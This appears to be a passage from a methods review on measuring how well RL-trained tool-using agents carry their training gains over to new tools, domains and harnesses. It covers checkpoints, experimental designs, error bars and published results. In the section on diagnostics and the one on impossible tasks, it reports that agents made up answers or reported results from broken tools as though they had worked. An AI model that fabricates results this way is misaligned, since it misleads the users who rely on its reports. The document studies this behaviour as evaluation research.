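Training a model directly on the changed tasks gives an estimate of what is achievable. A transferred agent's 18% looks quite good if this model scores 20%, but is a failure to transfer if it scores 80%. The model needs its own training tasks, separate from the test, and a large enough share of the budget. Its score is a useful reference but not a guaranteed upper limit. In Bai and colleagues' study, training on all 243 harness combinations, including the test ones, did worse than training on a well-chosen 18 with the same budget.

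### When to stop training and which checkpoint to test

OOD scores can differ a good deal between checkpoints from the same training run. Lv and colleagues tested their RL agent at several points in training on requests padded with irrelevant background. At step 80 it succeeded on 55% of them, which was 74% of its score on plain requests. At step 280 it succeeded on 61%, but that was only 67% of its score on plain requests. A researcher could therefore choose step 80 to show robustness or step 280 to show a high success rate.

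Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see any OOD scores, and the rule should depend only on in-domain results. Szot and colleagues, who trained by SFT, held back 4,000 trajectories and measured the model's loss on them every 200 updates. They stopped training if the loss rose five times in a row, and tested the checkpoint with the lowest loss. For RL, the natural counterpart is the success rate on development tasks from the training environments. A fixed number of steps is simpler, and Bai and colleagues used 300 throughout, but one method may have nearly stopped improving by then while another is still improving quickly.

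Teams that want OOD results to guide their training decisions need two sets of unfamiliar apps, one to consult during development and one to leave unused until the end.

### Testing more than two factors

A real change of supplier may alter the tool names, the format of the results and the recommended workflow all at once. Testing every combination soon becomes too expensive. Bai and colleagues faced this problem with five parts of the harness, each in three versions:

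| Component | Original | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Instructions inside a product description | Instructions inside a role-playing story |
| Tool interface | Original names | Related names, plus useless extra tools | Meaningless names, plus useless extra tools |
| Observation | Raw output | Output with server details added | Output with XML-style details added |
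| Context management | Full history | Summary and the last five turns | Summary in a file and the last three turns |
| Workflow | No fixed procedure | Plan first | Plan first, then check every three steps |

This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears six times and each pair of versions from different components appears twice. Statisticians call this an orthogonal design of strength 2.

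With L versions per component and each pair appearing λ times, the number of combinations is N = λL², so here it must be a multiple of 9. The Rao bound also requires N ≥ 1 + M(L − 1) for M components, which is 11 here. This equals the number of unknowns: an overall average, plus two differences from the original version for each of the five components. Nine results can't determine eleven unknowns, so the smallest N that meets both conditions is 18, with λ = 2.

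The same balance is useful in testing. Six combinations use the original tool names and six use meaningless ones, and both groups contain each system prompt twice, each observation format twice, and so on. If the group with meaningless names scores lower on average, the cause cannot be that it had more of the difficult prompts.

The design is much weaker at measuring interactions, where one change does more damage when another is also present. Ten pairs of components with four interaction terms each would add 40 unknowns, far too many for 18 results. Whether a change of tools hurts more in a new domain is a question about an interaction, so a tester should run all four pairings of domain and tools and save effort only on the other components. If prompt, observation, context and workflow have three versions each, nine balanced combinations of them are enough. Running each pairing under all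 nine takes 36 conditions, compared with 324 for every possible combination.

For testing, Bai and colleagues used another 18 of the 243 combinations. Each version again appears six times, but pairs of versions no longer appear equally often. For example, the product-style prompt occurs three times with the original tool names and only once with the related names. The average over all 18 is still a reasonable summary, but a comparison between the tool versions would partly reflect differences between the prompts.

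Every version in this test also appeared in training, and only the complete combinations were new, so the test measures whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Testing whether it can handle meaningless tool names it has never seen would require leaving that version out of training altogether. The useless extra tools should also be a separate factor, because both variants of the tool interface add them and change the tool names at the same time. This need not make the design larger, since a standard 18-row design has room for one factor with two versions and up to seven factors with three.

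Bai and colleagues did test their agents outside the 243 combinations, on two existing agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Both were new to the agents trained on the 18 combinations, but they differ from the training harnesses in many ways at once, so a score on them can't show which difference mattered.

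## Calculating how much of the training gain carries over

Running the base and trained models in all four cells produces eight success rates. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculations.

| | Nothing changed | New domain | New tools | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Trained model | 70 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| Training gain | 30 | 18 | 15 | 6 |

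When both the domain and the tools change, the trained model's score falls by 34 points, from 70 to 36. The base model, which never had the training, falls by 10 points under the same changes, from 40 to 30, so harder tasks best explain 10 of the 34 points. The other 24 points are training gain that did not carry over, since the trained model's lead over the base model shrinks from 30 points to 6.

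### The measures

Let G₀₀ be the training gain with nothing changed, G₁₀ the gain in the new domain, G₀₁ the gain with new tools and G₁₁ the gain with both.

| Measure | Formula | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gain | Trained score − base score, under the same conditions | How much did the RL help here? | 6 points with both changed |
| Carry-over | G₁₁ / G₀₀ | What share of the in-domain gain is left? | 6 / 30 = 20% |
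| Retention ratio | Trained score with changes / trained score without | How much of its old success rate does the agent keep? | 36 / 70 = 51% |
| Average held-in gain | Mean gain over the environments used in training | How much does RL help where it took place? | 30 points (one environment) |
| Average held-out gain | Mean gain over all other environments | How much does it help elsewhere? | 6 points (one environment) |
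| Interaction | G₁₁ − G₁₀ − G₀₁ + G₀₀ | Do the two changes together cost more or less than the sum of their separate costs? | 6 − 18 − 15 + 30 = +3 points |

Carry-over also works for a single change. It is 60% for the new domain and 50% for the new tools.

The retention ratio is the easiest measure to calculate because it doesn't use the base model's score, but it is also the easiest to misread. If RL had not helped once both the domain and the tools changed, the trained model would score 30, the same as the base model, and its retention ratio would still be 43%.

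Real results can look good or bad depending on the measure. On Lv and colleagues' padded requests, the base model fell from about 29% to 14% and the RL agent from 91% to 61%. The RL agent looks more fragile because it lost twice as many points, but it also looks more robust because it kept 67% of its score, compared with 48% for the base model. The training gain fell from 62 points to 47, so 76% of it carried over. That percentage is the relevant figure for judging what the training achieved, though a customer choosing an agent may care only about the 61%.

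The carry-over ratio becomes useless when the in-domain gain is small. If RL added only 2 points in-domain, a one-point difference in the gain elsewhere moves the ratio by 50 percentage points. Reporting both gains beside the ratio is safest.

In the example, the new domain alone reduces the gain by 12 points and the new tools alone reduce it by 15. If these losses added up, 3 of the 30 points would be left when both change. But 6 are left, so the interaction is +3. A positive interaction means that the losses overlap, and a negative one means that each change increases the loss from the other. For example, an agent with a negative interaction might manage an unfamiliar calendar when booking meetings, but not when it also has to learn how operating theatres work.

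### How large are the margins of error?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error for the difference.

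With 200 tasks in each cell and one attempt at each, the margin on the gain of 6 points is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 points. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 15, and the carry-over anywhere from about −10% to somewhat over 50%. The interaction depends on all eight scores, which gives it a margin of about 19 points, six times the +3 it is supposed to measure.

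The 24 points of lost gain have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the loss is almost certainly real, but the experiment can't show whether the two changes interact. Shrinking the margin of error on the interaction to 3 points would take nearly 8,000 tasks per cell, and an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 16,000. An 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gain would take about 960. This kind of power calculation is best done before anyone builds the tasks, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes it.

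All these figures assume that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same app are not. An agent that misunderstands one app's date format, for example, will fail many of that app's tasks. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where accounting for the grouping tripled the error estimate. Szot and colleagues' 100 test tasks cover only four apps, so for a claim about new apps in general they are closer to four observations than to 100. A clustered standard error corrects for this in principle, but an estimate based on four groups is very rough.

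### What pairing, repeats and seeds can fix

Pairing the scores is the easiest way to make the estimate more precise. The base and trained models attempt the same tasks, so the tester can subtract their scores task by task and calculate the standard error from those differences. Tasks that are easy or hard for both models then add much less noise. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the 6-point gain falls from 9.2 to 6.5 points, which is still slightly too wide to rule out zero gain.

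Pairing also reduces the margin on the interaction. For each question, the tester subtracts the training gain with old tools from the gain with new tools. The interaction is the average of this difference in the new domain minus its average in the old one. With correlations of 0.5 throughout, the margin drops from 19 points to about 13. Pairing can't reduce it much further because the two domains share no questions.

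Repeating each task addresses a different kind of noise, the agent's own inconsistency. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software issues. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Lv and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much between runs at that setting, partly because the software that serves the model is not fully deterministic. The lower temperature also cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it changed the performance they were measuring.

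Averaging several attempts is therefore better, but the benefit has a limit. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, k attempts per task multiply the variance of a score by

(1 + 2/k) / 3

Running each task twice removes a third of the variance, and running it four times removes half. Adding attempts can never remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Halving the variance in the worked example would again bring the 9-point margin down to about 6.5.

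Pairing and averaging work especially well together because most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from inconsistent answers, which averaging reduces. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two models must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. They must be 11 points apart with neither method, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both. Wang expects the largest benefit when the two models are very similar, so it may be smaller when comparing a base model with a version that RL has changed drastically.

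*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three attempts at each. This gives five paired observations, not fifteen, because repeated attempts at a task don't count as extra tasks. Each task's attempts should first be averaged into one score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also recommends this, and separates variation between tasks from variation within them because more attempts reduce only the variation within tasks.

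Neither method addresses luck in training. A different random seed can produce a different agent from the same recipe, and how different varies a great deal:

| Study | What was trained three times | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *WinDOM* (2026) | GRPO model that locates items on a screen | Range of 0.9 points in-domain, 0.4 to 0.6 on two other benchmarks |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) | GRPO models for mathematics | Standard deviation of about 0.5 points |
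| *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) | GRPO language agent | Standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, depending on the task |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) | Model fine-tuned to reason in Greek | Range of 7.7 points, more than any change of data or recipe made |

With three seeds, the 95% margin on the average is 4.3 × SD/√3, where SD is the standard deviation across seeds. The multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a margin of 1.2 points, while one of 6 gives 15 points. A team can't estimate the standard deviation from a single trained agent.

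The same trained agent supplies the scores in all four cells, so a lucky training run may raise all of them. The tester should calculate the gains and the interaction separately for each seed and see how much they vary. When comparing two training methods, the tester should use the same seeds for both. *The Illusion of Diversity* did this with GRPO and a variant, and at the smaller model size the variant led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the individual seeds. A lead this consistent is more convincing than the average alone.

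Testing many tool changes makes a false positive more likely. With twenty independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The *evalci* library offers standard corrections, such as Holm's method, and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

Adding more tasks, attempts and seeds doesn't make up for testing only one new domain and one new toolset. It would give a more precise estimate for clinics and the rebuilt lookup tools, but would provide very little evidence about law firms.

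### Points, percentages, odds and ranks

So far the gains have been in percentage points. Two other scales are common. Relative change divides each gain by the base score, so going from 40 to 70 is a rise of 75%. Log-odds use ln(p/(1 − p)) in place of the success rate p, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The example looks like this on all three:

| Scale | Nothing changed | New domain | New tools | Both changed | Carry-over, both changed | Interaction |
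|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 20% | +3 |
| Relative change | 75% | 50% | 44% | 20% | 27% | +1 |
| Log-odds | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 22% | +0.17 |

The 27% corresponds to the Transferability Index from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which divides the average relative gain on other kinds of task by the average relative gain on mathematics, the trained domain. It is higher than the 20% only because the base score is lower when both the domain and the tools change, so the same 6-point gain is larger relative to that base.

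The effect is much stronger when the base score is close to zero. An agent that goes from 2% to 6% has improved by 200%, and one that goes from 40% to 44% has improved by 10%, although both solve four more tasks in every hundred. In an extreme case from one of Lv and colleagues' tables, a small change to a tool's name raised an SFT-trained agent's rate of invalid calls from about 0.15% to 19.86%, which the table gives as 12,830% of the old rate.

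Averaging relative changes can make a loss look like a gain. Say an agent goes from 2% to 6% in one new environment and from 40% to 20% in another. The average relative change is +75%, but the average score has fallen by 8 percentage points.

Averages in points can also mislead by hiding one large loss. For example, gains of 12, 10, 8 and −18 points in four new environments average +3. A model that Xi and colleagues trained on a search task had an average held-out gain of 5.9 points despite losing almost 10 on household chores. Listing every environment and identifying the worst one makes such losses visible.

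Log-odds are most useful when scores are near 100%. Suppose training raises the score from 80% to 95% in the old domain and from 40% to 55% in the new one. Both gains are 15 percentage points, so carry-over measured in points is 100%. But training removed three quarters of the failures in the old domain and only one quarter in the new one, and carry-over measured in log-odds is just 39%. However, log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and few readers find them intuitive.

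To compute a rank sum, you rank several trained agents in each test environment and add up each agent's ranks. This prevents one environment with large score differences from dominating the comparison, but it discards the size of every difference and ignores the base model unless that is ranked too. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best-ranked agent scored below its base model in all three unfamiliar environments.

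For most reports, percentage points are the best main scale, with the raw scores beside them so that readers can calculate the rest. How to interpret the interaction depends on what counts as "no interaction". The calculation above assumed that losses add up, which predicts a gain of 3 points. If each change instead removed a fixed share of the gain, the prediction would be 60% × 50% × 30 = 9 points. The actual gain of 6 points is better than the first prediction and worse than the second, so the tester should choose between the two assumptions before seeing the scores.

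### Measures besides success

A success rate gives little indication of why an agent failed. Lv and colleagues also recorded four diagnostic measures, all available from the run logs.

The invalid-call rate is the number of invalid calls divided by all calls. It can reveal problems that the agent recovers from, though it misses calls that are valid but wrong. Partway through RL training, Lv and colleagues gave the distance tool a new name with the same meaning. Success fell only from 73.6% to 70.9%, but the invalid-call rate rose from about 2% to 7%. By the end of training, the new name no longer caused this problem.

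Counting repeated failed calls shows whether an agent changes its approach after an error. Lv and colleagues convert the count, n, into a score of e^−(n − 1), so one failed call scores 1, two score 0.37 and three score 0.14. The count itself is easier to read and contains the same information.

The number of calls per task usually measures efficiency. Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy BabyAI tasks, and its average fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 as its success rose. But a lower number can also mean that the agent is giving up or guessing. When Lv and colleagues set their trap with the ticket-price tool, an early SFT agent went from 2.2 calls per task to 1.6, while its accuracy fell from 66% to 21%. The fair comparison is between the number of calls and the length of the reference solution for the toolset in use.

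Testing whether an agent refuses correctly requires a separate set of unsolvable tasks, because the main test contains only solvable ones. Lv and colleagues made tasks unsolvable by deleting a necessary detail from the request or by making an essential tool fail with no substitute. They had another language model judge whether the agent had refused. Their RL agent often noted that the tool was unavailable and made up an answer anyway. They suggest this happened because every training task had a solution, so refusing never earned a reward. An agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on these tasks, so testers should also count refusals of solvable tasks.

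Running each task several times also lets us measure reliability. If an agent solves a task in c of m attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those m all succeeded is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass^k. A task solved in eight of ten attempts has a pass^5 of only 22%. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the issues at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. For an agent that books operating theatres, the share of tasks solved every time is arguably the most important of these measures.

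Evaluators need to run the same diagnostics on the base model in every cell. If the invalid-call rate rises more for the trained model than for the base model when the tools change, but not when only the domain changes, the trained model is probably still relying on the old interface. If its calls stay valid in the new domain but its success rate falls, the more likely causes are missing knowledge or a bad plan.

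## What tests show when only the tools or only the domain changes

The most detailed results on tool changes come from the sandbox of Lv and colleagues, where one tool can change while the questions and data stay the same. They trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions about places in Beijing, one with SFT for 800 steps and the other with GRPO for 280 steps. The GRPO agent made eight attempts at each question, and its reward was weighted 80% on the right answer and 20% on the right format.

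### Changing one tool at a time

On 880 new questions with the original tools, the base model answered 29.3% correctly, the SFT agent 82.3% and the RL agent 91.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each change. Where the table shows a range, it covers separate tests on different tools, usually the ones for distances, coordinates and adult ticket prices.

| Change | Base model | SFT agent | RL agent |
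|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym for the tool's name | 24.1–30.0 | 75.5–81.6 | 87.7–91.7 |
| Small addition to the name | 28.3–30.3 | 66.9–81.7 | 89.8–91.1 |
| Random name | 21.6–23.2 | 60.2–68.4 | 79.2–91.0 |
| New rule for calculating prices | 28.0–30.5 | 68.9–76.5 | 92.3–92.6 |
| Familiar tool forbidden | 19.1–22.8 | 40.8–57.1 | 64.3–73.5 |
| Call fails, message names a replacement | 22.7–23.5 | 48.9–65.1 | 88.5–90.0 |
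| Call fails, message gives no advice | 20.7–25.3 | 45.7–61.5 | 54.3–76.1 |
| Call returns nothing | 18.1–20.7 | 45.8–62.2 | 50.0–69.2 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical version of the sandbox | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

With 880 questions, the margin of error is about 2 points for a score near 90% and 3 points for one near 50%. It doesn't include chance differences between training runs, because Lv and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between seeds.

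Renaming tools mostly had little effect on the RL agent. Giving the coordinate tool a random name did not measurably change its score, and doing the same to the distance tool lowered it by 3.5 points. The base model lost 6 or 7 points in the same two tests, so the RL agent kept its whole gain from training. A random name for the price tool had a larger effect, lowering the RL agent's score by 12 points.

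The SFT agent lost 15 points when `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, but only 4 when it became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. The nearly identical name also led to more invalid calls, 17% against 5%. The agent probably kept using the old name it had learned when the new one looked almost the same, but switched to the new name when it was clearly different.

The new price rule tested whether the agents read a tool's description or relied on what the tool used to do. Some questions require the full ticket price, but the tool returns a discounted price, so the agent has to divide it by the discount factor in the description. In one example, the tool returned 18.8 and the factor had changed to 0.1, which makes the full price 188. The SFT agent quoted the new factor correctly but wrote 18.8 / 0.1 = 94, which is the answer for a factor of 0.2. The RL agent scored as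 well under the new rule as under the old one.

Lv and colleagues also added shortcut tools that do the work of two existing ones. Accuracy hardly changed for the SFT agent and fell by at most 4 points for the RL agent. The RL agent used the shortcuts for 4% to 15% of its calls, but the SFT agent used them for only about 1%. The SFT agent could ignore the new tools because the old ones evidently still worked. An agent can therefore score well on a test that adds tools without removing any, even if it hardly uses the new ones.

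### When a familiar tool is forbidden

The forbidden-tool test is harder because the old name is still in the list. In the earlier example, a ticket-price tool now covered only service fees. The coordinate tool, according to its new description, returns the location of the Eiffel Tower and exists only for testing connections, while a new tool does its old job.

At first sight, the RL agent's results with the coordinate tool contradict each other. Between steps 40 and 280 its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 73.5%, but its retention ratio fell from 93% to 80%. Both are true because the retention ratio divides by the score with the original tools, and that score rose faster:

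| RL agent | Step 40 | Step 280 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 54.0% | 91.4% | +37 points |
| Coordinate tool forbidden | 50.5% | 73.5% | +23 points |
| Retention ratio, tool forbidden | 93% | 80% | −13 points |
| Coordinate tool renamed at random | 51.3% | 91.0% | +40 points |
| Retention ratio, tool renamed | 95% | 100% | +5 points |

Training after step 40 also helped with the forbidden tool, but only about 60% as much as with the original tools. The rest of the improvement depended on the tool keeping its original function. A company that expects this tool to change would still do better with the checkpoint from step 280, since it solves more tasks. A researcher studying whether training makes the agent more dependent on its tools would look at the falling ratio. The ratio did not fall when the tool was only given a random name, so the agent had come to rely on the tool's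 function rather than its name.

The agent rarely called the forbidden coordinate tool, with a recorded rate of 0.14% at step 280. It also made fewer calls in total, 2.45 per task compared with 2.68 with the original tools, which suggests that it often skipped the lookup instead of switching to the replacement. For distances and prices, it sometimes used the forbidden tool, at rates of 6% and 5%, compared with 22% and 23% for the SFT agent.

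Averages over all 880 questions understate how much a tool change hurts performance on the questions that require that tool, because many questions don't. About a third of the questions involve prices. When the price tool was forbidden, the RL agent's overall score fell by 27 points, so it probably failed most of the questions that depend on that tool.

Lv and colleagues say that robustness declines as training continues. Their forbidden-tool results for RL fit this for all three tools, but the SFT results are mixed. Between steps 200 and 800, the SFT agent's retention ratio fell from 78% to 63% for the distance tool but rose from 32% to 50% for the price tool.

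### Failed calls, reversed steps and impossible tasks

A tool can also change by breaking. Lv and colleagues gave the agents a spare tool for each one that would fail, then varied what the failed call returned. The price tool shows the effect most clearly:

| What the price tool returned | SFT agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| A price, as usual | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| An error message that named the spare tool | 48.9% | 88.5% |
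| An error message without advice | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Nothing | 45.8% | 50.0% |

Naming the spare tool in the error message raised the RL agent's score by 34 points. The agent could follow an instruction but was bad at finding the spare tool on its own, even though the tool was always available. The SFT agent gained very little from the same message.

In a related test, the error message indicated that a code in the call had changed. When the distance tool returned an error indicating that it now required mode 3, the RL agent repeated the call with mode 3. The SFT agent took mode 3 to mean that the second place was now "the main point", and looked up a phone number instead. The RL agent's accuracy was 91.4% on two of the three tools but 68.5% on the distance tool, down from 78.5% at step 160.

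Lv and colleagues suggest that the SFT agent ignores errors because every call in its demonstrations worked, so it never learned to change its plan in response to a result. The RL agent made its own mistakes in training and lost reward when it ignored them.

This advantage nearly disappeared when the tools' dependencies were reversed. The RL agent fell from 91.4% to 43.6% and the SFT agent from 82.3% to 39.7%. Compared with the base model under the same change, RL kept 38% of its training gain and SFT 37%. Both agents often followed the old order, even though the new tool descriptions gave the new one. Between steps 160 and 280 of RL training, accuracy rose by almost 10 points with the original tools but fell by one point with the reversed tools. The SFT agent did worse than the base model at steps 200, 400 and 600, and overtook it only at step 800.

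Both agents handled impossible tasks badly. When an essential tool was broken and had no substitute, the base model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent 0.2%. In one case, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though the tool had worked. The RL agent sometimes refused and sometimes made up an answer, such as a distance of 10,000 metres. When a question left out the latitude of the second place, the RL agent reused the latitude of the first and reported 8,312 metres. This last error is more dangerous because the call is valid and the answer looks normal.

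To check whether the sandbox exaggerated these failures, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the map company Amap and retrained both agents. RL again did better than SFT with changed names and redirected calls. Both agents again struggled with empty results, and neither refused reliably.

### Moving the whole sandbox to medicine

The medical version changes both the tools and the domain, but it belongs here because it tested the same agents. The RL agent lost 3.5 points, the SFT agent lost 23, and the base model lost 2.5, so carry-over was 98% for RL and 61% for SFT.

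The result depends on when training stops. At step 80, the RL agent kept 77% of its score in the medical version, and by step 280 it kept 96%. Longer training helped with this change but hurt with the forbidden tools, which is a good reason not to describe an agent as becoming generally more or less "robust".

The 98% is impressive, but the test is mild because the chains of lookups stay the same. Some of the data may also be unchanged. In a published example, the medical facility `tyxbwszy` has the same coordinates as a place of that name in the geography tests. The agent could succeed by reading 12 new descriptions and applying a familiar plan, without knowing anything about medicine.

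### Can disturbed training data repair the losses?

If SFT agents ignore errors because they never see any in training, adding errors to the training data should help. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the SFT data with three kinds of disturbed examples. Some contained an unexpected result followed by a correction, some contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, and others used reworded tool names and descriptions.

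After 800 steps, forbidding a tool cut the agent's score by 4%, down from 50%. The agent refused 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%, and its good accuracy on solvable tasks suggests that it wasn't simply refusing everything. The RL agent, which was trained without disturbed data, lost 30% in the matching forbidden-tool test. Here the training examples mattered more than whether the agent was trained with SFT or RL.

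Training on one kind of disturbance mostly helped with that kind only. Training on refusal examples alone raised refusals to 99.2% but left a 39% loss with the forbidden tool. Training on rewording alone cut that loss to 15% but left refusals at 2.1%.

Two of the other results are less certain. Lv and colleagues describe one as a test of reversed dependencies, but its scores for the base model and the plain SFT agent match those of the medical test in their appendix. The drop in loss from 28% to 10% is therefore probably evidence about the move to medicine. In the other test, which redirects calls, the loss fell from 45% to 5%, but the appendix gives losses of only 21% to 41% for the same SFT agent. So there is no clear evidence that disturbed data solves the reversed-dependency problem, the hardest one in the table.

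Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tried disturbed data with RL. They started from ToolRL, a published GRPO recipe for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and replaced its 4,000 clean training examples with 3,984 disturbed ones. The disturbances were of three kinds:

- typos in the user's request, and rewordings of the request or the tool descriptions
- extra tools that are easy to confuse with the right one, mostly because they have the same name
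- misleading information about the cost or speed of tools, such as a tool with "Budget" in its name whose description lists a higher cost

They left out runtime errors on purpose. The test had 199 clean tasks from five existing benchmarks and 3,522 disturbed versions. In some of the disturbed versions, the agent's first call returned an error such as a timeout, and the agent had one more turn to make the right call.

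| | Base model | RL on clean data | RL on disturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Drop with typos and rewording | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drop with confusable tools | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Drop with misleading cost or speed | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Drop with runtime errors (not in training) | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The drops are in percentage points, each with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. The improvements over clean RL in the last two rows were highly significant in paired tests.

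Typos and rewording caused no loss that needed fixing. Misleading information about cost or speed caused the largest loss, and training on it recovered about a quarter of that loss. Some of this improvement came from training on the other disturbances. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on typos, rewording and confusable tools, success with misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It rose to 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information. However, this test changed more than the tools, because many of the requests also gained a condition, such as using the cheapest tool.

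Zhou and colleagues found that failures involving runtime errors fell from 808 to 702, which is surprising because training contained no such errors. The agent gave up without a second call in about 140 fewer cases, but made about 34 more wrong calls. They conclude that training on disturbed data makes an agent more persistent.

Disturbed RL clearly prevented a loss that clean RL had caused, but it is less certain that it improved on the base model. Runtime errors reduced success more after clean RL than they did in the base model, while after disturbed RL the drop was about the same as the base model's. Success with runtime errors was 37% for the base model, 32% after clean RL and 41% after disturbed RL, and the 4-point lead over the base model is within the margin of error.

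The scoring also favours persistence. It gives full credit for repeating the right call after any error, even when the user's credentials have expired and the call would fail again in a real system.

Training did not reduce confusion between tools with the same name, even though six of the 16 disturbances in training used confusable tools, five of them with identical names. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model is too small. One of the 32-billion-parameter models they tested showed no drop, which supports this explanation, but OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini lost 15.7 points, slightly more than the small RL agents. The tool-call format may be part of the problem. A call contains a name and some arguments, so when two tools share a name, only the arguments can distinguish them. Giving the tools different names would be simpler than more training.

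All these tasks require a single correct call, apart from the retry after an error. They can't show whether disturbed training would help on longer tasks, where errors accumulate.

### Changing the harness as well

In practice, tools often change together with the software around them. Bai and colleagues studied this by training some agents in one plain harness and others across 18 of their 243 combinations. They tested both groups in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, which neither group had used. The tasks came from ClawGym-Bench (general work with files and tools, like the training tasks), PinchBench (research, coding and scheduling) and JobBench-Easy (considerably harder professional work).

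| Model and benchmark | Other combinations: base / one harness / 18 harnesses | Claude Code: base / one harness / 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ClawGym-Bench | 18.1 / 37.3 / 52.8 | 33.9 / 39.0 / 45.4 |
| 4B, PinchBench | 32.7 / 45.6 / 56.2 | 32.7 / 41.0 / 51.5 |
| 4B, JobBench-Easy | 7.2 / 10.2 / 13.6 | 6.8 / 5.8 / 14.8 |
| 30B, ClawGym-Bench | 34.8 / 48.1 / 58.6 | 37.6 / 46.0 / 49.6 |
| 30B, PinchBench | 49.1 / 54.5 / 59.0 | 51.5 / 50.3 / 59.8 |
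| 30B, JobBench-Easy | 8.4 / 14.8 / 15.5 | 7.0 / 10.1 / 14.2 |

All the trained agents in the table used GRPO. In Claude Code, the 4-billion-parameter model trained in one harness scored 5.79% on JobBench-Easy, slightly below its base score of 6.78%. The 30-billion-parameter model fell from 51.48% to 50.25% on PinchBench. Each score is an average of three runs, and Bai and colleagues give no margins of error, so these drops of about one point are best read as no gain. That is still a weak result after 300 training updates, especially as the same two agents gained 3 and 5 points in the other combinations. With PPO, an older RL method, single-harness training beat the base model in all six Claude Code comparisons.

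For the larger model, Bai and colleagues also report ClawGym-Bench scores in the plain harness. The agent trained in a single harness scored 59.8% there, 48.1% in the other combinations and 46.0% in Claude Code. The agent trained in 18 harnesses scored 59.6%, 58.6% and 49.6% in the same three settings. Varied training removed almost all of the loss in new combinations of familiar parts and barely changed the plain-harness score. It removed much less of the loss in Claude Code, where the agent still scored 10 points lower than in the plain harness.

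The choice of the single training harness matters too. Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model in three other single harnesses and averaged its scores on the three benchmarks. In Claude Code, the agent trained in the plain harness scored 28.6%, while one trained in a more elaborate harness, with renamed tools, extra useless ones, summarised history and compulsory planning, scored 36.1%. Training across 18 harnesses reached 37.2%, only slightly more, so a comparison with the plain harness alone would overstate the benefit of variety in Claude Code. Variety had a larger advantage in the other combinations, at 40.9% against 35.8%.

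These results can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the tools. As judged by a model from the agents' trajectories, training across harnesses most improved how well agents kept track of progress, followed the required workflow and recovered from errors. Their handling of the tool interface also improved, but less. An agent that fails in Claude Code may therefore know how to use the tools but lose track of its progress.

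### Keeping the tools and changing the domain

Chen and colleagues trained an agent on mathematics and tested it in other subjects with the same Python interpreter. Because the agent had only one tool, the test can't show whether an agent that has learned to choose among several tools will choose well in another subject.

The results of Bai and colleagues contain a test with more tools, although they didn't present it as one. Their agents work with files, a command line, a code interpreter, a search engine and a web reader. The same 18 harness combinations serve all three benchmarks, so going from ClawGym-Bench to PinchBench or JobBench-Easy changes the tasks and leaves the tools alone. The training gains of the 18-harness agents, in percentage points, are:

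| Model and harness | ClawGym-Bench | PinchBench | JobBench-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, other combinations | 34.7 | 23.6 | 6.4 |
| 4B, Claude Code | 11.5 | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| 30B, other combinations | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 30B, Claude Code | 12.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

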